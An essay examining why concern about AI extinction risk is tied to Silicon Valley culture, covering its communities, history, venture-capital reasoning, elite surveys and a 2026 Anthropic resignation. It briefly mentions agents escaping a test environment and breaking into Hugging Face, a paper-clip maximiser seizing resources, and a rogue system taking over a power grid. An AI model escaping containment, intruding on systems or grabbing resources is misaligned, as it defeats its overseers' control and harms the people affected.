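# Why worry about AI risk is linked with Silicon Valley culture

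## The people, the places and the criticism

AI-risk concern is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and that preventing this deserves high priority. The writers and organisations that did most to spread it cluster around San Francisco, and many of the people in them are young, well paid and trained in mathematics or computer science, though not everyone who holds the belief works in technology. Critics have emphasised these connections. Some see the concern as a sales pitch for the industry's own products, while others see it as the private preoccupation of a small subculture that has come to shape public policy.

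People worry about AI risk because AI companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals over long periods with nobody supervising each step. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), philosophers and computer scientists who expect catastrophe think that more capable systems will increasingly act this way and that their goals will probably conflict with human flourishing. One reason is that developers instil goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour in training, and systems sometimes learn something the developers didn't intend. Another is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so even a system with a harmless-sounding aim would have reason to gather them at people's expense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, retold by the writer Mark O'Connell in The Irish Times, is a superintelligent machine told to make as many paper clips as possible,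 which converts all available matter, including people, into paper clips and the means of making them. The argument now also depends on how fast AI could improve. AI companies already use AI to write most of their code, and if they automate the rest of their research, their systems may improve faster than anyone can check them. In remarks to a Senate subcommittee, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo guessed at about a 50 per cent chance of that automation by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo is a former researcher at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) who now leads a forecasting nonprofit.

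### Who the groups are

Rationalists are the community that grew around the blog Overcoming Bias and the forum LessWrong. They want to reason better, and they write at great length about cognitive biases, probability and decision theory. They were also early to worry about AI. In *Rat Traps*, a critical but affectionate essay on their blogs, Han notes that outsiders take them for libertarians, though only about a fifth of respondents chose that label in the 2024 survey, the closest thing to a census of the community.

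Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their money or careers. The movement began with global poverty, but many of its thinkers have since turned to advanced AI, pandemics and nuclear war. One motive for this shift is longtermism, the view that effects on the long-run future are among the most important considerations in ethics. On this view, extinction is terrible both for the people it kills and because it prevents all later generations from existing, so even a small reduction in its probability can outweigh a large benefit now. Many effective altruists are not longtermists, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years can be alarmed without being either.

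The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, advocates and forum writers who work on AI risk. The name can mislead, because many people outside the community also work on making AI less harmful. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that "AI safety" should cover all such work, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation, and they complain that people in the field often treat those subjects as marginal. Research and advocacy on these and other present harms, such as surveillance, poor labour conditions and concentrated power, is usually called AI ethics. One of the best-known figures in AI ethics is Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models. Some people in AI ethics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that companies are already causing.

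Accelerationists are technologists and investors who want AI developed faster and regard concern about AI risk as mistaken or harmful. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made their case in a widely read 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. Accelerationists are at least as much a part of Silicon Valley as the people they call "doomers", which counts against any theory that Silicon Valley culture in general causes the worry.

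The same people appear under several of these headings, and there is disagreement about who counts as an effective altruist. The guide to the factions in TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* lists Eliezer Yudkowsky as an effective altruist, although he founded LessWrong and is the central figure of the Rationalists. Holden Karnofsky founded Coefficient Giving, which funds effective altruist causes and much AI safety work. He now works at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. TPR describes her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, as someone people consider aligned with effective altruism. He says he is not a member, and Daniela has said she does not identify with the term, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*.

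### From mailing lists to AI companies

Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had all written about machines outgrowing human control by the mid-1960s. The present community began later, on the transhumanist mailing lists of the 1990s, whose members discussed using technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both took part. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer who never went to high school or university, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a hostile essay by Ian Duncan, dates the whole subculture from that year. Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring superintelligence about, but within a few years he came to think it would be deadly unless its makers first solved some very hard problems. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,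 began working on those problems. Bostrom, who is Swedish, set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, which gave the worry a base in academia, and published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014.

Yudkowsky split LessWrong off in 2009 from Overcoming Bias, where he had been writing. Overcoming Bias was then a group blog and is now the economist Robin Hanson's personal blog. Yudkowsky's long series of essays, the Sequences, became the LessWrong community's founding texts. Han remembers that the press hardly noticed this circle of bloggers even as their influence in Silicon Valley grew, and that an attentive reader of their discussions could watch the formation of the group that later became Anthropic.

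By then the institute had moved from Georgia to the San Francisco Bay Area, and it later settled in Berkeley. Rationalists moved there to be near it and one another. Duncan describes a ceremony about humanity's possible extinction, held in a Berkeley concert hall in December 2025, where many of the nearly 500 people present worked for organisations trying either to build AI or to contain it. AI companies had been growing in the same area, and some of the people who most feared the technology were now building it. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015 with the declared purpose of making advanced AI benefit everyone, and a group of its staff, including Dario Amodei, left and founded Anthropic in 2021.

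### The mid-2010s

People began to argue openly about the link with Silicon Valley in the mid-2010s, when concern about AI risk was still marginal. O'Connell spent some months at that time listening to believers in San Francisco, London and Oxford for his book *To Be a Machine* (2017). He recalls that AI was then an abstraction with hardly any presence in ordinary culture. He thought of the people he met as the "Cassandras of Silicon Valley", did not believe them, and took their ideas as a sign that rationalism, pushed far enough, could amount to a kind of madness. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews came away worried from an effective altruism conference at Google, where AI had crowded out other causes. The dispute had little practical importance at the time. The believers had a few small institutes, some donors and a book, and neither side could point to a machine that did anything very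 alarming.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation brought the old argument to a far larger audience. Coxon is British and was 27 at the time. The Wall Street Journal's profile of him, republished by Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, describes someone who closely resembles the type critics have in mind. He won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, earned a mathematics degree from Cambridge, spent time among London's Rationalists and tried commodity trading before moving to San Francisco and joining OpenAI in 2023. He moved to Anthropic in May 2026. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a language model, and colleagues did not know him as a campaigner on safety.

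On the evening of Tuesday 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that people who make AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that senior staff who sound measured in the press had told him privately of their fear. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reproduces most of the thread. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence". He said many at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's people understood it well but raced anyway because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that he had been at Anthropic four months and gave up his equity by leaving.

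He was less sweeping in interviews. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him telling CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. He feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

Two of his former colleagues backed him within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting an AI system to act as its makers intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. O'Connell's column attributes a figure of about 10 per cent to Coxon, but the posts show it was Hubinger's. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel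 prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and within days he and the heads of rival companies were calling for a slower pace. An incident in July had already made such warnings easier to take seriously, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

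The thread drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence; Representative Ted Lieu pressed his existing bill to require a "kill switch"; Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Republican leaders in the House showed no sign of urgency. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

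President Trump dismissed the fears, and China called the American executives' concerns "fearmongering". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Later in the month, a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, describe it as an attempt to present effective altruism as a cultish fringe with Amodei among its founders. The adviser wrote that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families".

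Critics also objected to the publicity. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, argued that an advocacy network had spread the message. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter that takes his side, gives the timings: the Wall Street Journal published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and the first three people to repost him with comments, all within a quarter of an hour, worked for groups that campaign or publish on AI risk. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, went further in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), calling Coxon a long-standing believer who had entered the industry and chosen his moment, though he accepted that the belief was sincere. Coxon concedes part of this, saying that he decided alone to leave and then took advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who spread his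 words quickly. Sacks has good grounds for saying that the episode contained a forecast and no leaked secret, and Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower" for much the same reason. The organised publicity helps explain how far the warning spread, but it isn't evidence about whether Hubinger and Marks meant what they wrote.

Much of the press reported the warning with alarm, and several essayists asked who was giving it. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, saw the suspicion that it was a stunt as a sign of how deeply people distrust the industry. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball faulted journalists for hardly asking where such claims come from, and blamed a myth of "super-smart men" that technology companies had cultivated and then come to believe. O'Connell had not changed his mind in ten years, except that he now thought the prophecies helped the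 industry raise capital.

Coxon has also become a critic of Silicon Valley culture. He told New York City Council on 5 October that AI companies work on a "startup mindset" of moving fast, breaking things and fixing them later, which he thinks suits a photo-sharing app but not something as powerful as AI (The Korea Times, *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, 2026). Ball criticizes the same culture but draws nearly the opposite lesson from it.

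### Culture, cause and truth

Critics of AI-risk concern often merge three claims: that the community around it has a certain culture, that this culture caused the belief, and that the belief is therefore wrong. These claims appear close together in a passage from Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. The writer calls the habit of putting probabilities on extinction "extremely Silicon Valley", ties it to venture capitalists' practice of betting on ten wild plans hoping that one succeeds, and objects that nobody has a basis for such numbers anyway.

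The claim about culture is descriptive, so surveys, memoirs and reporting can support or correct it. Much of it is hardly disputed. Rationalists have their own vocabulary and canon, for example, and in Berkeley they have their own winter ceremony.

It is harder to show that the culture caused the belief. That would require knowing whether people outside the culture reach the same belief, whether people inside it often don't, and which came first for those who have both. Coxon's history is one reason for caution. He read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school in Oxford and joined the Rationalists in London, years before he lived in California. If a culture formed his views, he found it in books, online and in a shared house in London, and the software industry came later.

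Whether the belief is wrong depends on what AI systems will be able to do, what goals they will acquire and how well people can control them. Talking Points Memo addresses this question with its remark about baseless numbers and with a complaint from Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the industry, that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. Marcus thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but he found Coxon's account of the companies plausible and disconcerting.

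## How Silicon Valley came to expect to solve world-scale problems

People who try to prevent human extinction have to believe that a fairly small group can help prevent it. Critics of AI-risk concern often find this belief as odd as the fear that AI could cause extinction. They think the belief came from Silicon Valley, where engineers and investors were promising to remake society long before many of them worried about superintelligence. Historians have traced that promise to the 1960s, and the economics of software and venture capital help explain why it has lasted.

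### From the communes to *Wired*

In 1964 students marching for free speech at Berkeley hung punched computer cards round their necks. To them, computers stood for the bureaucracy they hated, and soon for the Vietnam War. By the mid-1990s writers in the same region were presenting computers as tools of personal freedom that would flatten corporate hierarchies and make states disappear. Fred Turner, in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), explains the reversal through the career of Stewart Brand, a Stanford graduate who spent thirty years introducing hippies to engineers.

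Between 1967 and 1970 tens of thousands of young Americans left to found communes. Turner calls them the New Communalists and distinguishes them from the radicals who organised political parties and marched against the war. The New Communalists had given up on politics and expected small-scale technology and a change of consciousness to succeed where it had failed. They rejected the military but read authors whose ideas had developed around military research, including Norbert Wiener. His cybernetics treats machines, organisms and societies as systems that exchange information. Someone who takes that literally sees a society with problems as a system that a good engineer could repair.

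Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog*, first published in 1968, offered the communes deerskin jackets, geodesic domes, Wiener's books and Hewlett-Packard calculators. Later editions printed letters from technology researchers beside reports from rural hippies. Commune members could liken their project to the achievements of American science, and engineers could think of their circuits as tools of liberation. Brand brought the two groups together again in 1985 with an online forum, the WELL, and members of his network helped create the magazine *Wired* in 1993. In 1995, Turner recounts, Brand claimed in *Time* that the computer revolution was the true legacy of the sixties, and that protest and Woodstock could be forgotten.

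Two British media scholars attacked this outlook in the same year. In *The Californian Ideology*, Barbrook and Cameron (1995) describe a mixture of cybernetics, free-market economics and hippie libertarianism, held together by technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. They attribute it to a "virtual class" of programmers, engineers and media workers. These workers were well paid, set their own pace and looked to work for self-fulfilment, but had no secure jobs. Many disliked American inequality but also benefited from it. Barbrook and Cameron suggest they could avoid this conflict by believing that new technology would somehow solve the country's social, racial and economic problems without any sacrifice on their part.

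In their essay, Barbrook and Cameron also dispute the industry's account of its own history. They point out that IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the US Defense Department asked for one, and that California's libertarian chip makers willingly joined a state-sponsored cartel when Japanese competitors threatened them. Their alternative is Minitel, the network that France's nationalised telephone company built up by giving away terminals.

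The two histories conflict over whether business took over the counterculture. Barbrook and Cameron think it largely absorbed the work of the radicals who had pioneered community media. Turner denies that anyone stole the counterculture's ideals, since the communards had embraced technology and entrepreneurship from the start. He follows one network closely over decades, and his version is better evidenced. If he is right, the habit of bypassing politics was there before the money arrived. Barbrook and Cameron were writing a polemic, and Schneider (2023) calls it one in the title of an interview with Barbrook, *Polemic Becomes Canon*. Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired* and one of their targets, treated the label as a European criticism in *The California Ideology* (The Technium, 2011). Marc Andreessen has since adopted it, telling The New York Times that the ideology was "real and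 correct", according to *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well* (Schneider, 2025).

"The Californian Ideology" (1995) mentions AI only briefly, as a wish for a golem, a strong and loyal slave. Barbrook and Cameron never considered that the slave might disobey. They were sure that people would always have to invent and build the machines, but the automation of AI research now puts that in doubt. They also mention the Extropians, the Californian transhumanists whose mailing list Yudkowsky and Bostrom both used, so the culture the essay describes is directly linked to concern about AI risk.

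### Solutionism

Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian-born critic of the technology industry, gave the habit its usual name, solutionism, which means treating a social or political problem as one with a technical solution. In an extract in Policy Options, he describes people who recast complicated social situations as tidy problems with computable answers, or as processes that the right algorithm could optimise. He warns that their remedies may do more damage than the problems they are meant to solve.

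Morozov's other objection, in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), is that much of what solutionists want to fix isn't broken, because inefficiency, ambiguity and opacity are often "virtues in disguise". A legislature that takes a year to pass a law, for example, gives the people the law would hurt a year to object. Software that cut the year to a week would also remove that protection.

Powell (2013), in *Book review* for the London School of Economics, found some thoughtful examples in the last chapter of Morozov's book but thought he hardly took his critique beyond the superficial. A critic who uses the word "solutionism" still has to show, in each case, that the technical answer is wrong.

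Concern about AI risk partly fits this description. Alignment research can turn a dispute over who should control powerful machines, and who should bear the danger, into a technical question about how to give a machine the right goals. But part of the problem is technical. If developers can't predict what a system will learn from its training, better laws alone won't enable them to. Many of the most frightened people also now want a pause, a ban or a treaty, which are political remedies that would stop engineers from building something.

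### Reach, wealth and the missing failures

Serving one more customer costs unusually little in software. A builder needs roughly twice the land, materials and labour to house twice as many families. But a company that has written a program for a thousand people can supply it to a billion for the price of servers and support, and a change one engineer makes in the afternoon may reach all of them by evening. People who do this work can easily come to see the whole world as the normal scale for a project.

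They have also seen it work in politics. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, describe how Google, Wikipedia and other internet companies fought the Stop Online Piracy Act in 2012. The bill would have made them liable for hosting material that infringed copyright. The companies asked their visitors to contact Congress. A huge number of protests followed, and support for the bill quickly disappeared.

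Technology donors bring the same expectation to charity. Mark Zuckerberg and his wife announced that they aimed to "cure, prevent, or manage all diseases" within their child's lifetime. Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Calculating Philanthropy of Silicon Valley*, an article in a magazine for donors, reports that 60 per cent of the $15 billion given by America's 50 largest donors in 2017 came from technology fortunes. It also reports that only 7 per cent of donations from Silicon Valley's private foundations went to charities in the Valley. Rick Williams, who runs a foundation that gives locally, told the magazine that these donors see their work as changing the world and naturally expect their giving to do the same. One charity leader had received a detailed pitch for a phone app that would solve homelessness.

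The reasoning behind the app is wrong because homeless people need flats, and the millionth flat costs about as much to build as the first, whereas a program costs almost nothing to copy. Other problems are more like software. Once someone has developed a vaccine, each further dose is cheap, and Philanthropy Roundtable credits Bill and Melinda Gates's vaccine programme with saving about 8 million young children. AI risk resembles both kinds of problem. If a researcher found a dependable way to align AI systems, every company could copy it for very little, but an agreement between rival companies and rival states to slow down would have to be negotiated and policed like any other.

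Early wealth can add to the confidence. A founder who is a billionaire at 30 has good evidence of being able at something. But to conclude that the same ability will work on schools, disease or the fate of humanity, the founder has to credit the fortune mainly to talent and assume that the talent is general. Barbrook and Cameron object to the first assumption, saying that entrepreneurs exaggerate their own "creative act of will" and forget the public money and other people's labour behind it. Rich Karlgaard of Forbes, who has spent his adult life in Silicon Valley, objects to the second. In an exchange that Philanthropy Roundtable quotes, he complains of a "nerd fascism" in which only people with the highest IQs have legitimacy. These are observers' impressions, and only research on overconfidence can show whether successful people do reason this way.

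Newcomers may pick up this confidence because they hear mostly from people who succeeded. Suppose that 1,000 people start companies on wild ideas and that each has a 1 per cent chance of success, whatever their talent. About ten will succeed. Those ten will give the talks and fund the next generation of founders, and all of them can truthfully say that sensible people told them it was impossible. The other 990 could say the same, but nobody invites them to speak. Someone who learned about business from the speakers would conclude that founders should ignore doubters, though the doubters were right 99 times in 100. Social scientists also have trouble finding founders who failed. When Broockman and colleagues surveyed technology founders, those whose companies had shut down were under-represented, probably because their old email addresses no longer worked.

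### The arithmetic of venture capital

Venture capitalists do see the failures, since they pay for them, but they back long shots anyway. A fund might put $10 million into each of 30 companies. If 29 fail and return nothing, and one returns 100 times the investment, the fund turns $300 million into $1 billion. Over ten years, that is a return of nearly 13 per cent a year before fees.

The fund's profit depends almost entirely on the winner. If the winner had returned only 30 times its stake, the fund would have broken even. Backing a company that fails costs the fund $10 million, while turning away the one that succeeds costs it $990 million in lost profit. A pitch with a possible hundredfold return is therefore worth accepting, on average, whenever its chance of success is above 1 per cent. An absurd company with a one-in-thirty chance of multiplying the money by 100 is worth more to the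 fund than a sensible one that is certain to double it, because the absurd one returns 3.3 times the stake on average.

Any one fund can do much worse than the average. If each of the 30 companies independently has a one-in-thirty chance of the hundredfold return, the probability that none achieves it is (29/30)³⁰, or about 36 per cent, and the investors then lose everything they put in. They can accept this risk because they put only part of their wealth into any one fund. In practice, many companies return something, but a few big winners still matter far more than the rest.

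Founders learn what investors want to hear. In a Rolling Stone interview reposted in Balloon Juice's *Late Night Open Thread* (2025), Adam Becker, a science writer and critic of the industry, said that start-up culture depends on hype. A product has to change the world, not just be widely used, and people end up talking about their companies in religious terms. Founders who believe their pitch will probably deliver it better than those who don't, so the founders who get funded can be mostly sincere.

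### Pitching a company and predicting the end

Many AI researchers have a "p(doom)", their personal probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. In September 2026, current and former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic were comparing theirs in public. Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, wrote that month that the exchange reminded him of young founders pitching to investors who know that most or all of the founders are bluffing to some degree. He suspected that some researchers would choose 27 per cent just to stand out.

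He allowed that extinction might be "a very real risk", and he thought critics on the left were too quick to dismiss the warnings as a trick. But he considered extinction a poor frame for thinking about AI, because any smaller disaster looks trivial beside it. He would rather people asked what would happen if a rogue system took over the electrical grid in the Pacific Northwest and locked everyone else out.

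A venture fund's returns and the longtermist case for preventing extinction both depend mostly on one extreme outcome. Someone used to thinking about investments this way may find the longtermist argument less strange than other people do.

Investors can rely on rough guesses for reasons that don't apply to extinction. They make many bets, so their errors tend to average out, and they can lose only what they put in. Within some years they also learn which companies failed, so an investor with bad judgement loses money and eventually clients. Humanity can go extinct only once, the loss would fall on billions of people who never agreed to the bet, and nobody would be left to correct the estimate. Our survival so far is weak evidence that the risk is low, since only a species that survived can look back on its record. Repeated bets help an investor, but they make ruin more likely for anyone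 who stakes everything each time. Someone who takes a 10 per cent risk of ruin ten times has only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving.

This supports Marshall's doubts about the numbers. Nobody can score a p(doom) of 10 per cent against one of 30 per cent as they could an investor's record, so neither deserves the authority that a precise figure seems to have. It also counts against building superintelligence in the spirit of a start-up, which was Coxon's complaint about his former employers. Phillips (2026) identifies a real fault in the calculation when he jokes that an investor's losses won't matter if the world ends. The fund in the example loses $10 million whether a company goes bankrupt or destroys humanity, so it could sensibly back a project whose risks would be indefensible for everyone else.

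Marshall's comparison also doesn't account for the size of the estimates. People in venture capital learn to take a one-in-a-hundred chance seriously, but Hubinger's estimate is more than 10 per cent, and founders are better known for exaggerating the chance of success than of disaster. Pitching to investors may make people more willing to state such a number, but it doesn't explain why the number is high. People also can't avoid judging the risk by refusing to give a figure, because a government that leaves AI alone is acting as though the risk were small.

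### What technology elites believe

Few studies have measured what Silicon Valley's leaders believe. The best survey is by Broockman and colleagues, who drew founders and chief executives at random from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, and tried to reach 4,245 of them in February 2017. They received 691 replies, a response rate of 16 per cent, and analysed those from American citizens and residents. For comparison, they also surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

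Three-quarters of the founders had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9 per cent had supported Donald Trump. Most wanted higher taxes on the rich, and 82 per cent supported universal healthcare even if it meant raising taxes. Yet 82 per cent also wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, and 74 per cent wanted trade unions to lose influence, compared with 18 per cent of Democratic donors. Offered four combinations of policy, most founders chose one that was less popular with every other group in the main surveys.

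| Group | Regulate tightly, redistribute | Don't regulate tightly, redistribute | Regulate tightly, don't redistribute | Do neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 17.9% | 60.1% | 2.8% | 19.3% |
| Democratic donors | 62.6% | 34.7% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Republican donors | 2.8% | 20.9% | 1.6% | 74.7% |
| Millionaires among the public | 31.8% | 30.3% | 9.1% | 28.8% |

Barbrook and Cameron were therefore half right. Only 23.5 per cent of the founders agreed that government should do nothing beyond defence and policing, compared with 43.8 per cent of ordinary Democrats. But the founders disliked regulation about as much as Republican donors did, and self-interest doesn't fully explain this. Ninety-three per cent thought it fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, and 96 per cent of a separate group of founders thought it fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Most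 Democrats and Republicans among the public did not think the florists' increase was fair.

Some of these attitudes seem to form before people enter the industry. The researchers also surveyed Stanford undergraduates, and 57 per cent of computer science majors chose the founders' favourite combination, compared with 39 per cent of biology majors. That suggests the industry attracts people who already think this way, though the students may also have been thinking of their future interests.

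The founders, then, largely shared the aims of the welfare state but trusted entrepreneurs more than officials to achieve them, a combination that could easily lead to solutionism. The survey had no questions about whether they thought they could solve the world's problems or whether they feared AI, and it is nearly ten years old. The New York Review of Books noted during the 2024 campaign that a number of technology moguls were backing Trump after shunning him twice.

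Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021), in *A class for itself?*, studied a much richer group, the 100 wealthiest people in technology on the Forbes list for 2017. Ninety-four were men, and their average age was 54. The researchers approached all 100 but got only one face-to-face interview, so they collected 49,790 tweets from the 30 who had verified accounts in English, and the same number from a random sample of American users. Words related to merit appeared in 4,633 of the wealthy group's tweets and 2,267 of the random sample's. Torpey told Inverse that belief in meritocracy is among the strongest features of this elite's worldview.

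The word counts only weakly support such a strong claim. The researchers counted words without regard to context, and their list for "merit" includes "great", "value", "edge" and "plus". "Great" is one of the most common words in the elite's tweets, but an executive who calls a new product great isn't saying who deserves to be rich. Public relations staff may also have written some of the tweets. Together, all the themes the researchers measured explained only about 5 per cent of the difference between the two groups.

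They also looked for a sense of mission in the letters that 17 of the 100 had written when pledging to give away at least half their wealth, and on the websites of 60 charitable foundations. They often found talk of making the world better. According to the paper's summary, the technology elite are similar to other very rich people in this respect, but according to its discussion, they have a more expansive and positive vision. The evidence that this sense of mission is peculiar to technology is therefore weak. The foundations' mission statements focus mainly on education and research, but neither "state" nor "government" is among their 50 most common words, which fits Turner's history.

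Newer research suggests that billionaires don't represent everyone who works in the industry. Hebrew University's *What Values Drive the Architects of Our Digital Future?* reports that technology workers are liberal but far from uniform, and that support and quality-assurance staff have more in common with other professional elites than with software developers. Dmitry Epstein, one of the researchers, calls the popular picture of a cohesive class misleading.

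### Confidence and fear

People who are confident that they can solve the world's problems don't always fear that AI will destroy the world, and people with that fear aren't always confident. Andreessen is confident and doesn't share the fear. Yudkowsky is afraid and has very little confidence that anyone will solve the problem in time. Amodei seems to be both confident and afraid, since he runs a company that builds the technology he warns about. Philip Ball, a sceptical essayist in Prospect, has neither the confidence nor the fear.

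Critics say that optimism about technology and fear of AI share a premise, that technology will decide the future. Schneider describes AI companies as announcing a new disruption of everything that might end in paradise or cataclysm, while the rest of society waits to see which. The writer George Gilder, who supports free markets and does not oppose technology, also criticizes this premise. In the conversation that Philanthropy Roundtable quotes, he says that people who expect computers to take control of the future exaggerate the importance of their own era, their own companies and themselves. Yudkowsky's change of mind gives some support to the idea of a shared premise, since he continued to believe that superintelligence was coming. But he lost his confidence that it would turn out well, so the fear can't simply be the same attitude as the earlier optimism.

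Fear of AI and confidence in one's own group can also work together. A person who feared AI and had no special confidence in anyone would presumably want everybody to stop building it, but for someone who believes their own group is unusually able and responsible, the same fear becomes a reason to build it first. Coxon described Anthropic's reasoning in much the same way.

Other critics think the fear is part of the sales pitch. Phillips observes that a modestly useful product with some faults won't attract a trillion dollars, whereas a company that claims it could end the world seems to control the future. The economics blog Noahpinion counters that such a pitch would put customers off, comparing it to selling a microwave oven that cooks perfectly but paralyses its owners and has a 2 to 25 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. Investors may respond differently from customers, though. In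 Talking Points Memo's *Can AI Even Devise Its Own Messaging Strategy*, Marshall argues that venture investing rewards claims of disruption because investors dread missing out, and that years of making those claims have left AI companies with a serious reputation problem among the public.

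## The argument from wealth and self-interest

Critics who suspect that fear of AI serves somebody's interests disagree about whose. Some point to the programmers, who get to do important work, or to the billionaires who pay them. Others point to the AI companies, which supposedly gain either free advertising or rules that shut out their competitors. Most of these critics accept that the fear can be sincere, but think that people easily believe what suits them and that others can profit from those beliefs.

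### A cause that suits programmers

Dylan Matthews made the best-known early version of this argument in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), after attending the effective altruism conference at Google's Mountain View campus that summer. He wrote that the movement was full of technology workers and that its ideas increasingly reflected their "class position and interests". He complained that people with computer science degrees had persuaded one another that the world's greatest need was more computer science. Several people told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

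Self-interest can shape worry about AI without anyone lying. A programmer looking for the world's most important problem will notice the ones a programmer could work on, and friends with the same training will find the choice sensible. An anonymous commenter who sympathised with effective altruism, but had never fully accepted it, made the same complaint, joking that if the trendy jobs were in potato farming, some members would be warning about the threat from tubers. If these critics are right, the worry should be stronger among people whose skills it makes valuable than among people with nothing to gain.

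Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, answered that people focused on AI were a minority and that dismissing the suffering of the poor was indefensible. They pointed out that the woman who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving had spoken at the conference just before the panel on AI. They accepted that the movement needed to become more diverse and less pleased with itself.

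Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, complained that critics call people who worry about AI uninformed if they aren't computer scientists and self-serving if they are. He added that Bostrom came to the subject from philosophy and that Yudkowsky had wanted to build AI before he wanted to restrain it.

The best reply came from a commenter answering the potato joke, who argued that the belief that faster progress might kill everyone is a very poor excuse for someone who builds AI for a living and wants to feel good about it. This is a good defence of people inside AI companies, but it works less well for an ordinary software engineer who wants a more meaningful job, because AI safety offers one. Another commenter noticed that the community's remedies seemed designed to make AI work properly rather than to prevent it, as one might expect from people who like the technology. That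 objection is weaker now that many people in the community want a pause or a ban.

Timnit Gebru directed the accusation at the donors rather than the workers. In Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), published weeks after Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, she wrote that a mostly white and male movement was driving the field's research agenda and had set off a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. This part of her case is hard to dismiss, because people who feared AI helped fund the founding of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

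### Multiplying by 10⁵²

Matthews also attacked a calculation by Bostrom, who had estimated that the future could contain 10⁵² human lives of 100 years each if people learned to travel between the stars and run minds on computers. If that estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, the expected number of future lives is still 10⁵⁰. Reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, is then worth 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom understated his own case by comparing it to a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10²⁰. On either figure, this tiny reduction in risk is worth more lives than any vaccine programme could save.

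Matthews objected that nobody could tell whether a $1,000 donation to an AI charity would cut the risk by one part in 10¹⁷ or one part in 10⁶⁵. A cut of one part in 10¹⁷ would save an expected 10³⁵ lives, while a cut of one part in 10⁶⁵ would save practically nobody. He also thought the reasoning would justify almost anything. In a passage that Matt Ball (2021) reposted in *My expected value is bigger than yours*, a wizard says that humanity will die out unless you pay him $10 to cast a spell. Even if he has only a one in 10²⁰ chance of being right, the $10 buys an expected 10³² lives. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

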